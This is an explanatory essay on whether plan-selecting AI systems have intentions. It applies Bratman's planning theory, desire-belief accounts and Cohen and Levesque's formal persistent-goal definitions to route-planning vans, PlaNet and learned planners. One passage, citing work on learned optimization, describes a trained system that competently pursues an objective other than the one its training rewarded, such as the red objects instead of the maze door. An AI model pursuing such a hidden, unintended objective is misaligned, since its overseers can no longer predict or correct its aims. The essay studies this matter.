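# Do AI systems that select plans have intentions? The planning theory of intention applied to search-based and learned planners

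## What does a plan-selecting AI system do, and what would it be for it to intend something?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by first working out what different actions would lead to. Chess programs, satellite navigation and many robots work this way. A plan is a structured set of future actions, such as a list of turns through a city. A plan-selecting system generates candidate plans, predicts the result of each, ranks them and acts on the best. People do something similar when they work out how to get to the airport, and once they have chosen the train, we say they intend to take it. In the philosophy of action, an intention is the state of being settled on doing something. Whether a machine is in that state, or a similar one, when it starts to carry out its top-ranked plan depends partly on how the machine works and partly on what intending is.

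Computer scientists have found it harder to say what it would be for a plan-selecting system to intend something than to say what the system does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a work on the safety and accountability of autonomous systems, describes intention as a contested term in the field. It cites Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems, which called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

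### The parts of a planner

A driverless van has to carry a parcel from a depot to a clinic across a river. Its software has a predictive model, which takes a starting point and a sequence of actions and returns what would probably happen. The model contains a map with travel times and an estimate that the drawbridge will be up with probability one in four. A generator proposes sequences of turns, in this case three routes. The drawbridge route takes 12 minutes if the bridge is down and 32 if it is up, the tunnel takes 18 either way, and the ring road takes 25. An evaluator turns each prediction into a score, here the expected number of minutes, where fewer is better. The bridge gets 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 32 = 17, the tunnel 18 and the ring road 25. A choice rule then selects a route. This van's rule is to take the candidate with the best score, so the van sets off for the bridge.

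Until that last step, the software only considers the three plans. It stores the tunnel and bridge routes in the same format, and a number smaller by one sets the bridge route apart. An evaluator that counted only arrival within twenty minutes would have picked the tunnel from the same map, because the tunnel is certain to meet that limit and the bridge has only a 75 per cent chance.

Real systems fill these four places in different ways. The generator can seldom list every plan (three options at each of twenty junctions make about 3.5 billion routes), so most of the engineering goes into limiting the search to promising candidates. The model and the evaluator can be learned instead of written by a programmer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses PlaNet, a 2018 system that learned both from experience, as its worked example. PlaNet has a learned model that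 estimates the current state of its surroundings, a transition model that predicts the next state from the current one and an action, and a reward model that predicts how much reward a state will bring. At each time step, it sets up a probability distribution over action sequences of a certain length. It generates many sequences, rolls each one forward with the transition model, estimates the total reward along the predicted path, and uses the results to refine the distribution. It repeats this procedure at the next time step.

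PlaNet belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A *reward* is the number the system receives at each step, and designers use it to define the task, for example by adding points for a delivery and subtracting a few for every minute. A *policy* is whatever takes the system from situations to actions, whether a lookup table or an elaborate search. Researchers call a system *model-based* if it has an explicit predictive model to consult and *model-free* if it has none. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines *decision-time planning* as the capacity to select immediate actions by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future ones. Some systems instead run simulations earlier, in the background, to improve a policy that afterwards reacts without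 looking ahead. These systems have no candidate plans to choose from when they act, so the question about intention arises most directly for decision-time planners.

### Planners that nobody programmed

Engineers wrote the search procedure in both the van and PlaNet, although PlaNet learned the models that the procedure uses. A planner can also arise without a search procedure in its code. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training by gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that improves the result on the training task. Nobody chooses the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. It might be a collection of rules of thumb or a search.

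*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard description of this possibility. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, and it may produce a network that is also an optimizer. The paper contrasts optimizers with a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in but runs no search of its own, since the person who designed it did the searching.

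So we can't tell from behaviour alone what kind of system we are looking at. A second van could have a network trained on a million deliveries that now turns towards the bridge whenever the van carries a parcel for the clinic. To an onlooker it looks just like the first van, but it hasn't compared the bridge with any other route. The difference shows in unusual situations. If the map marks the bridge as closed for repairs, the first van's search selects the tunnel, while the second van may well drive up to the barrier.

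Bush and colleagues propose a test for planning that can be applied to networks whose inner workings are unknown. By this test, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The test does not require an explicit model of the world, so a model-free network can pass it, and Bush and colleagues report that one trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban does. Three years earlier, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* called the extent of such implicit planning an open question. A *learned planner* is a trained network that forms and evaluates plans internally although nobody programmed it to. Some language models may be learned planners, but other kinds of network can be too.

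With a learned planner, it is also unclear what the evaluator favours. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to the door or, just as competently, to the red objects, since either aim would have earned the same reward in training. To find out what such a system aims at, we have to look at the objective it uses in its search, because the reward that shaped it is only a clue to that objective.

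### One word, three meanings

The word "intention" and related words have several meanings, which discussions of AI often confuse. *Intentionality* is a technical term that Franz Brentano brought into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent them or stand for them. Beliefs, hopes, fears and intentions all have intentionality, but a belief about dinosaurs is not an intention to do anything. Similarly, the van's map is about streets, at least in the modest sense that its entries stand for them, but that does not give the van an intention to drive down any of them.

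Not everyone keeps to this usage. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) defines intentionality as a behavioural profile made up of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. This definition is much closer to what philosophers mean by intention.

The other two meanings both concern action. The philosopher Michael Bratman writes in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), "We do things intentionally, and we intend to do things." He might start his car intentionally, and he might intend to start it, though intending to start it does not guarantee that he will. Each can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book, and so has an intention for the future but has not acted on it. In its other example, which goes back to Elizabeth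 Anscombe, a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern finds out that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither wanted nor intended the harm.

This raises two questions about the van. As it turns out of the depot towards the river, is it turning intentionally? And does it already intend to turn left on the far bank in ten minutes? Answering yes to the first question leaves the second open, and the second concerns plans, since most of a plan lies in the future. Some philosophers, including Anscombe's followers, would not separate the two questions so sharply. They hold that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, if only in a slight sense. Most work since the late 1970s has treated intention for the future as a state of mind in its own right, and philosophers have disagreed about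 what that state consists of.

### Intention as desire plus belief

On the older view, intending something requires no mental state beyond desires and beliefs. In 1963 Donald Davidson explained the intention with which someone acts in terms of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A woman flips a switch with the intention of lighting the room if she wants the room lit, believes that flipping the switch will light it, and has a want and belief that are related in the right way to her action. Bratman (1992) calls this a "glue theory" because it adds only the relation that joins the action, the desire and the belief. Robert Audi and others extended the approach to future actions. On their view, to intend to fly home on Sunday is to have a suitable desire and a belief that one will do so.

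Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives a modern version with exact conditions. An agent intends that some result come about if, for some behaviour and some situation,

1. the agent desires the result;
2. the agent believes that the situation will arise, and that the behaviour would then make the result more likely;
3. were the agent to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would, without further practical reasoning, produce enough motivational force to set the behaviour going.

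Motivational force is the strength of the desire multiplied by the rise in the probability of its satisfaction. On this account, the belief required is weak, so a basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line in the last second intends the ball to go in, despite knowing that such shots rarely do.

On this account, the force of a desire is its strength multiplied by how much an option raises the probability of satisfying it, much as a planner multiplies value by probability. Suppose the van has one desire, of strength 10, that the parcel arrive within twenty minutes. If it stays parked, the chance is zero. The tunnel raises the chance to 1, for a force of 10; the bridge raises it to 0.75, for a force of 7.5; and the ring road does not raise it at all. An ordinary planner that scores each route by value times probability gets the same ranking. It would do so even if the parcel had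 some chance of arriving without the van, because that baseline is subtracted from every option equally. The predictive model stands in for belief, the evaluator stands in for desire, and the choice rule connects them, so on this account nearly any route-finder intends to deliver its parcels.

That requires very little, and a definition of intention can require even less. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition from the legal theorist Duff, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. The paper suggests that a reward for X could count as wanting X, and that training could supply something like the belief by making the acts that lead to X more probable. It then concedes that this may stretch the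 concept of belief too far, since an agent with no model cannot know whether X is possible. Treating the reward as a desire also looks doubtful. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a network's actions no longer depend on its training objective once training is over, so the reward plays no part in its choices, whereas the van's evaluator plays a part in each of the van's.

Whether a predictive model counts as a belief is a separate dispute. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reports the objection that the outputs of AI systems cannot generally be taken to reflect stable inner states that play the role of beliefs, and treats the matter as largely empirical. The objection is weaker against a route-finder, because its map is a stored state that every choice draws on. Sinhababu offers only sufficient conditions for intention, along with an account of what intentions consist of in humans,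 and allows that artificial intelligences could have intentions made of something else. His account could therefore show that a machine has an intention, but not that it lacks one.

The reduction of intention to desire and belief also faces older objections. Davidson came to think that his first account left out people who intend to act but have not yet taken any step. Someone can also want to do something and believe they will do it without the desire and belief being connected, which is hardly intending. Bratman rejects the reduction because people settle on plans in advance, and those plans guide and coordinate their actions in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not.

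Sinhababu's third condition, that the desire and the belief lead to the behaviour "without further practical reasoning", already bears on this. The turn that the van is making now meets the condition. Whether the left turn on the far bank meets it depends on the software. If the van will run its whole search again before it gets there, further reasoning stands between its present state and that turn, and even this undemanding account gives no clear ground for saying that the van intends the turn.

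### What hangs on the answer

If the van intends to cross the bridge, one can expect it to keep to that route through small changes in traffic and to fit the rest of its trip around it. If it has only ranked the bridge first, one has to watch the scores to predict its route. Intention also matters when judging harm. If the model predicts that the van will wake people along the quay and the evaluator ignores noise, waking them is a side effect, foreseen but not aimed at. If the plan is to sound the horn so that a sleeping man will come down and move his car, waking him is a means, because the plan fails unless he wakes. Jeremy Bentham drew a similar distinction between directly and obliquely intentional consequences, and applying it to a machine requires some view of what the machine intends. Intention also bears on who is responsible for the damage. Chiappetta and Mahari describe cases in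 which liability cannot be properly assigned because the developers lacked the mental state that the law requires, the users were too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties.

As a remedy, they propose that evaluators rate a system from 0 to 4 on each of the five dimensions and take the plain average. One dimension is temporal commitment, which includes keeping up a plan under interruption. A system that scored 0 on commitment and 4 on everything else would still average 3.2, which is in the second-highest of their five levels. That score may be good enough for deciding how closely to supervise the system, but it is much less clear whether such a system intends anything beyond its next move.

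The van has not yet left the depot's street when a new report puts the chance of a raised bridge at 35 per cent instead of 25. The bridge route now scores 19 and the tunnel still 18. A driver who had decided on the bridge might well not reconsider to save a minute. If the van's software runs its ranking again, the van takes the tunnel, and the earlier ranking has no effect on the result. Being committed to a plan here means having adopted a plan that controls later conduct and reasoning and is somewhat resistant to being reopened. Does ranking a plan highest amount to being committed to it?

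## What is an intention on Bratman's planning theory?

Bratman's planning theory of intention is an account of how a driver who has decided to take the bridge differs from one who merely thinks, for the moment, that the bridge is the better route. On this theory, to intend to do something later is to have adopted a plan that includes it. The plan is often sketchy, but it shapes what one goes on to think about and do. The theory grew out of papers from the early 1980s, including *Two Faces of Intention*, and Bratman (1987) set it out in full in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

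Bratman starts from intentions for the future, whereas earlier philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, had mostly started from intentional action. Someone who is already turning the key would not normally say that she intends to start the car, because she is starting it, and Bratman takes this as a hint to study the future case first. He also uses "plan" to mean the mental state of having a plan, which belongs in the same category as beliefs and desires. A recipe or a list of turns is only an abstract structure, and people can consider one without adopting it.

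Some philosophers deny that any such state exists. *Disjunctivism about Intending* describes the plan-state view as overwhelmingly predominant and rejects it. It proposes instead that someone who acts with the intention of opening a door is either opening it intentionally or failing at it in a certain way, and that the two cases share no state of intention. If that is correct, it is a mistake to look for such a state inside a person or a machine. The case for looking depends on how much the supposed state explains, so it matters exactly what the state is supposed to do.

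### A flight home on Sunday

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* illustrates the theory with an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Suppose it is Friday, and the traveller, Ruth, wants to fly home on Sunday but also wants to stay until Monday to see a museum. She knows she can't do both, and decides to fly on Sunday. Her desire to see the museum may be as strong as before, but she now intends to go home on Sunday as well as wanting to.

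Ruth's intention controls her conduct. If she plans to take a taxi at six and sees that it is six, she will normally at least try to take one, whereas if she merely wanted a taxi, her desire would just be something to weigh against the fare. The intention also resists reconsideration, or reopening the question of whether to keep a plan. Ruth doesn't compare Sunday with Monday again each time she walks past the museum, although she would if the airline cancelled the flight. She also reasons from the intention. She takes it as given that she is flying on Sunday and asks how to get to the airport, which she wouldn't need to work out if she merely liked the idea of flying then.

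On Friday her plan includes a flight but not how she will get to the airport. The plan is partial because it fixes some ends or times and leaves means or details for later. It is also hierarchical, with ends at the top, means to them below, and further steps below those. She can therefore reconsider one level while holding the others fixed, such as by deciding between a taxi and a bus without reconsidering whether to go home. The plan does not include every movement she will make. Bratman describes a skilled basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot and knows he will stop on his left foot to do so. The player need not intend to stop on that foot, because people plan at a level of detail that suits their skills.

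### Consistency, coherence and stability

A person can rationally have conflicting desires. Bratman could want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. He calls a person's intentions *weakly consistent* if they could all fit into one plan that doesn't contradict itself, and *strongly consistent* if they could all fit into one plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are true. Other things being equal, rational intentions must be strongly consistent.

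Ruth has arranged to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon, and the only limousine to the airport leaves that afternoon. The two intentions would be weakly consistent, since meeting a friend and taking a limousine don't contradict each other. But they would fail the stronger test because she believes that the times clash, so she drops the limousine without looking at its price. This compatibility filter, which Bratman calls a filter of admissibility, screens out options that conflict with plans already adopted. Ruth then compares only the remaining options, a taxi and a bus after the meeting, for speed, convenience and cost. A pure ranking would score the limousine as well, with a penalty for missing the friend, and a cheap enough limousine could win.

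*Means-end coherence* requires an agent who has adopted an end to settle, in time, on the means she believes necessary for it. Ruth is not at fault if she doesn't know on Friday how she will get to the airport. But if it is time to leave on Sunday and she still intends to fly but hasn't decided how to get there, her plans are incoherent. She can fix this by choosing the taxi or by giving up the flight. Means-end coherence rules out the combination of intending to fly and not having decided how to get there, but it doesn't determine which of the two she should change.

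*Stability* is the demand that Ruth not keep reconsidering what she has decided. In *Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman describes it partly as a rational pressure against reconsidering a plan without new information. If Ruth comes to believe that she can't fly on Sunday, she has to think again, but if she hears that Monday's fares are slightly lower, she may reasonably leave her plan alone. Donald Davidson had compared an intention for the future to an interim report on what now looks best, which comes close to describing how the delivery van ranks its routes. Bratman finds the comparison misleading because it hides the reasons for keeping to a decision even when a new report would favor a different option.

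### Why settle anything in advance?

We plan ahead, rather than "just cross our bridges when we come to them", as Bratman puts it, partly because deliberation takes time and attention. At six on Sunday, with her luggage in the lobby, Ruth would find it hard to think through when to go home. By deciding on Friday, she can use that day's thinking to guide what she does on Sunday. The same limits explain why her plan is partial. On Friday she doesn't know what the traffic will be like, and a minute-by-minute schedule would take effort to make and probably need redoing.

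The other reason is coordination, both with herself and with other people. Once she has settled on Sunday evening, she can promise her friend the afternoon and give up her hotel room, and her husband can arrange to meet her when she lands. None of them could plan much around her merely wanting to fly on Sunday. Bratman calls the ability to settle on coordinating plans "a kind of universal means", because it is useful for very different goals.

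An agent that could deliberate instantly and without using any resources would not have to settle things early because of limited resources. It might still have to settle them early for the sake of other people, who might need to know on Friday where it will be on Sunday. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) based a design for artificial agents on the argument from limited resources.

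Someone can accept all this and still side with Audi, or with Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland, who also reduced intentions to desires and beliefs. If Ruth wants to fly on Sunday more than she wants anything incompatible with it, and believes that she will, that is enough to get her into the taxi and to give her something to plan around. According to Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Audi's account also seems to explain why carrying out an intention makes sense. On this account, someone who forms an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than anything else, and philosophers commonly assume that desires provide reasons. Mintoff still considers it a large and open question whether the reduction works.

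Bratman points to cases in which a person's desires and beliefs favour neither of two options. Suppose two Sunday flights are equally convenient and cost the same, yet Ruth picks the seven o'clock and from then on plans around it. A reductionist can reply that picking it made her want it more, but then something other than her earlier desires and beliefs settled the choice. Ruth might also want most of all to fly on Sunday, and predict from experience that she will, while still making up her mind. These cases challenge the reduction but don't refute every version of it. Bratman describes his argument in *Two Faces of Intention* as indirect, since he tries to show how much a theory can explain without the reduction.

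A more careful reductionist could add whatever is missing, and Bratman considers two such additions when he discusses theories that build intentions out of volitions, or acts of will. The first is a belief that one will succeed. This is too strong, because a cyclist can intend to stop at the bookshop on the way home while doubting that he will remember. The second is a belief that success is more likely than not. If Ruth thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of completing each of two independent errands, her chance of completing both is 36 per cent. She could then rationally intend each errand but not the pair, although intentions are supposed to combine into larger plans.

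The other addition is a disposition to keep certain volitions consistent with one another. Bratman objects that this looks arbitrary, because nothing explains why the agent should treat these volitions specially. This objection is weaker, because if some bundle of desires, beliefs and dispositions did settle questions, prompt a search for means and rule out conflicting options, the remaining disagreement would be about what intentions are made of, and we could still use these roles to tell when an agent had one.

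### Is incoherence a fault in itself?

Other critics accept that people make plans but doubt that the norms have any force of their own. Bratman states their challenge fairly in a text for Lund University (2016). People often want things that can't both happen, or want an end without wanting the means, and nobody minds, so the critics ask why plans are different. They suspect that someone who makes her intentions coherent gains only a tidier mind. Bratman traces the challenge to a 1991 paper by Hugh McCann and to later work by Joseph Raz and by Niko Kolodny, who supplied the phrase "psychic tidiness".

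In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) says that a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. Raz thinks that reasons for taking means come from the value of what the means make possible. A mother who cares only about her career has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, even though feeding the child is not one of her ends. Someone choosing between two equally good films who intends to see the first may still have just as much reason to see the second. If she buys a ticket for the first, she has a better reason to see it, but that reason comes from having the ticket.

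Yet Raz also accepts that a person who fails to take the means to his ends is irrational, and in the same way whether the ends are good or evil. This is difficult to explain without a special norm. *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility* describes a strategy that Raz applied to means-end coherence and Kolodny extended to consistency. Suppose Ruth intends to fly, believes that she must take a taxi to do so, and doesn't intend to take one. She may have no good reason to fly, or no good grounds for her belief about the taxi. If she has good reason to fly and good grounds for her belief, she has good reason to take the taxi and is failing to respond to it. In every case she has made a mistake that ordinary reasons can explain.

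Bratman partly agrees about the murderer. He thinks intentions provide what he calls framework reasons, which determine which options are relevant and admissible, rather than the basic kind of reasons that desires and beliefs provide. Framework reasons get their force from how much the whole practice of planning helps people satisfy their rational desires. A sceptic can therefore ask why anyone should follow the practice on an occasion when it doesn't help. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) and related work, Bratman later answers that a planner who reflected on the norms would have reason to keep them, because they support her ability to govern her own life. If Ruth intends to fly on Sunday and also intends something that rules it out, it isn't clear where she stands, so she has nothing definite to govern herself by.

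Other defenders adjust the norms. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, models a version of the consistency norm on earlier refinements to means-end coherence, and takes it to be immune to the sceptics' counterexamples. Whoever is right about the norms' authority, people who adopt plans generally look for means and drop conflicting options. Someone asking whether another agent has intentions can rely on that fact without settling the dispute.

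### Two linked video games

Bratman argues against the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. In the first of a series of imagined video games, he guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, and this first case is consistent with the Simple View, since he may also have intended to hit it.

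Next, Bratman plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He tried equally hard at both, with the same skill and the same doubts, so if he intended to hit the first, he also intended to hit the second. He can rationally intend both in this version. In the last version, the games are linked so that the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Bratman knows he can't hit both, but hitting either is difficult and earns a reward, so he sensibly tries for both. He again hits target 1 intentionally. By the Simple View, he intended to hit it, and by symmetry he also intended to hit target 2. Since he knows he can't hit both, having both intentions would be irrational. But he is playing sensibly, so he can't have had both, and since he had the same reasons for each, he didn't intend to hit either target.

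Defenders of the Simple View can say that the player intentionally hit one of the two targets, but not target 1 in particular. That would be right if he had fired a single shot at two targets too close together to aim at separately. In the linked games, though, he watches target 1, steers by it, and stops when he sees that he has hit it. Defenders can also say, roughly as McCann did, that the reward justifies having inconsistent intentions. Bratman replies that the reward gives the player a reason to try for each target, which he can do without intending to hit each of them. This will not convince a critic who thinks that trying to hit something involves intending to hit it. *Consistency Among Intentions and the ‘Simple View’* argues that the example fails to disprove the Simple View, but holds that there are other reasons to reject it.

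Perhaps the player intends to try to hit each target, or to hit target 1 if he can. Bratman introduces the term *motivational potential* for the things an agent can do intentionally in carrying out an intention, whether or not the agent intends them. Hitting target 1 is in the motivational potential of the player's intention to try. His other plans are evidence that he doesn't intend to hit it. If he did, he would rule out anything he believed incompatible with hitting it, starting with aiming at target 2 in the hope of a hit.

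On Sinhababu's desire-belief account, by contrast, the player appears to intend both hits, because he meets its conditions for each target. A defender of this account would have to agree with McCann that inconsistent intentions are sometimes harmless. For Bratman, skilful behaviour directed at a result is not enough to show that the agent intends it.

### What the bombers have to work out

The same method separates what an agent intends from what it merely expects. Bratman imagines that he intends to run a marathon and believes that he will wear down his sneakers. He also intends to get to the track by nine, as a means to running the race. The second intention leads him to work out how to get there, and guides him on the way. But he doesn't look for ways to wear down his sneakers, or check during the race that they are wearing down properly. If he never checks, that is a sign that he doesn't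 intend the wear. Checking wouldn't prove that he does, because he might look at them for another reason, such as to estimate how far he had run.

In the 1987 book, he applies the distinction to two bombers who both want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children inside to terrorize the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant. He knows that the children in the school next door will die, but after much worry he has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. The deaths are a means for Terror Bomber and a side effect for Strategic Bomber. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes the passage, in which Bratman adds that he is mainly interested in the psychology behind this distinction and less in the moral principle of double effect. Under that principle, causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible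 when causing it as a means is not.

The psychological difference shows in what each bomber does next. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they are in school. Bratman imagines a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to reject it as incompatible with his plan, while Strategic Bomber can consider it on its merits. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would have to adjust his aim. *Contrastive Intentions* applies the same kind of test to Ben, who foresees that his action will kill a family but does not have to work out how to kill them. It also cites experiments by Joshua Knobe in which ordinary people said that someone had brought about a foreseen effect intentionally, but most avoided saying that the person intended it.

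Bratman allows that an agent can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In a passage quoted in Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, he does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. People use the word "intentionally" partly to hold one another responsible, and people are still responsible for harm they foresaw but did not want. Bratman lets this concern affect what counts as done intentionally, but not what the agent intends, because otherwise we would credit people with intentions that play no part in their reasoning.

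Strategic Bomber considered the children's deaths and decided that the whole package, deaths included, was better than the alternatives. If he intends everything he decides on, he intends the deaths. Rozeboom reports in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz avoid this conclusion by denying that people decide on whole packages. Bratman accepts that they do, but denies that deciding on a package means intending every part of it. The same applies to planners. If an evaluator lowers a route's score for noise and the van takes the route anyway, the noise's effect on the ranking is no evidence that the van intends to make noise.

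Di Nucci objects that the example leaves the bombers' beliefs unclear. Suppose both believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy, and both know that they can't do one without the other. They then have the same goal and the same beliefs, and Di Nucci asks where the difference in intention comes from. He uses the question against the principle of double effect. In his view, Terror Bomber is to blame for choosing the killing as his means when destroying the plant would have served as well. The case is less of a problem for the planning theory, because it resembles Ruth's choice between two equally good flights. Two agents can share their desires and beliefs and still settle on different plans. The difference shows when circumstances change, for example if the school closes for a holiday and Terror Bomber needs a new plan while Strategic Bomber can go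 ahead.

### The roles of an intention

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains that Bratman treats requirements such as consistency and coherence as part of what it is to have a plan, not as optional advice for planners. An agent can occasionally fail to meet one of these requirements and still have intentions, as the forgetful cyclist does when he rides past the bookshop. It is much harder to say that an agent has intentions if its adopted plans play none of the following roles.

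1. An intention settles a practical question. The agent stops deliberating about whether to do the thing, even if another option was equally good.
2. It controls conduct. When the agent believes that the time has come, it acts, or at least tries to, without deciding afresh.
3. It resists reconsideration. By default the agent leaves the question closed, sometimes even when new information would have changed the original decision, but it reopens the question if it comes to believe that the plan can't succeed.
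4. It starts a search for means. The agent works out how to achieve what it intends, in stages if necessary, and early enough to use the answer.
5. It filters options. The agent excludes actions that it believes incompatible with its adopted plans before it compares the rest.
6. It guides the agent towards the intended result. The agent keeps track of whether the result is coming about and adjusts what it does if it is not.
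7. It creates pressure for repair. If the agent notices that its intentions conflict, or that one of them lacks a necessary means, it tends to revise them until they fit together.

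## Can intention be defined as a goal that persists?

Bratman described these roles in ordinary English, but building a machine with intentions requires more exact conditions. The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque proposed some in *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987) and worked them out at length in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). Roughly, to intend something is to have the goal of achieving it by one's own action, and to keep that goal until one believes one has achieved it or never will. The definition uses only beliefs, goals, actions and time, so it is a reduction, like Audi's, but it adds a persistence that plain desires lack. If the definition works, a planner can have intentions without a separate state of intending, as long as it has beliefs and goals and keeps and drops those goals in the right pattern.

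Cohen and Levesque offered their formulas as a specification for people who design agents. Creel (2005) points out in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that Cohen and Levesque did not expect the agents themselves to reason with the formulas.

### From possible worlds to persistent goals

Suppose a robot in a repair shop has to bring a valve from the storeroom to a workbench, and let p stand for "the valve is on the bench". In this logic a *possible world* is a complete history, a single line of events from past to future. The robot doesn't know which history is actual. It believes p, written BEL(p), if p is true now in every history it considers possible. If it doesn't know whether the lift works, the lift works in some of those histories and not in others.

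The robot has chosen some of these histories, and GOAL(p) means that p is true in all the chosen ones. Cohen and Levesque require every chosen history to be one that the robot considers possible, a condition they call *realism*. This prevents the robot from having goals it believes are impossible. It also has the odd result that everything the robot believes becomes a goal, because whatever is true in all the possible histories is true in all the chosen ones.

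In the formulas below, which leave out the agent's name, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ◇ "now or at some later time" and □ "now and always". LATER(p) is short for ¬p ∧ ◇p, so p is false now but will be true. An *achievement goal* is a goal to make something true that the agent believes is false:

A-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p)

The robot believes that the valve is not on the bench, and in every history it has chosen, the valve gets there later. So far, the goal could disappear a second after it formed. A *persistent goal* adds a condition on dropping it:

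P-GOAL(p) = A-GOAL(p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

BEFORE(x, y) means that if y ever comes true, x comes true by then. The robot gives up the goal only if it has come to believe that the valve is on the bench or that it never will be.

The robot could have this persistent goal and wait for somebody else to bring the valve. An intention therefore has to concern the agent's own action. For an action a, the definition is:

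INTEND(a) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS(a))? ; a))

The question mark indicates a test that must succeed at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". The robot is committed to having done a immediately after believing it was about to do a. If a is pressing the lift button and the robot bumps into the button while reversing, it hasn't done what it intended.

The definition for intending a state of affairs is longer, because the agent may not yet know which actions will bring it about:

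INTEND(p) = P-GOAL(∃e DONE([BEL(∃e′ HAPPENS(e′ ; p?)) ∧ ¬GOAL(¬HAPPENS(e ; p?))]? ; e ; p?))

Here the robot is committed to having done some sequence of actions e that ended with the valve on the bench. Just before e, it must have believed that it was about to do something that would put the valve there, and it must not have chosen that e should fail to put it there. The last condition deals with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He had taken it for granted that the drive would not kill his uncle. By realism, the drive did not kill the uncle in any of his chosen histories, so the death does not carry out his intention.

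### An empty shelf and a cancelled order

The robot sets off at nine and finds the shelf empty at ten. Under the definition, it can change its plan but can't drop the goal yet, because there may be another valve in the annexe. Then it learns that the shop has scrapped its last valve and that nobody makes them any more. It now believes □¬p, so the definition allows it to drop the goal. Realism requires it to, because its chosen histories must be ones it still considers possible, and the valve never reaches the bench in any of those.

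Now suppose the valve is on the shelf, but the customer cancels the order at half past nine. The robot believes neither that it has delivered the valve nor that it never will, so it must go on and fetch a valve that nobody wants. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the robot is fanatically committed. They therefore define a version of the goal relative to a reason q, which adds a third way out:

P-R-GOAL(p, q) = A-GOAL(p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

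If q is "the customer still wants the pump repaired", the robot may drop the goal when it hears of the cancellation. It doesn't have to, and a robot that carried the valve to the bench anyway would still satisfy the formula. The reason q can also be another of the agent's goals, which produces a structure that resembles Bratman's hierarchy of ends and means. It can also be another agent's intention, and Cohen and Levesque use this case in a preliminary account of commitments between agents.

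Whether the BEFORE clause is true depends on what actually happens later. Suppose two robots are in exactly the same state at nine, and at ten a fault wipes the goal from one of them. By the definition, that robot never had a persistent goal, even at nine. Creel notes that agents can be mistaken about their own commitments, since they may not know whether the BEFORE clause is true of them. An engineer couldn't find out by inspecting the robot's memory at nine, either.

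### How much of Bratman's theory follows?

*Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 survey page on theories of agency, lists seven properties of intention that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman. Four are the search for means, the filter, the tracking of success and the freedom not to intend side effects. The other three are that agents believe their intentions are possible, do not believe they will fail to carry them out, and under certain circumstances believe they will succeed.

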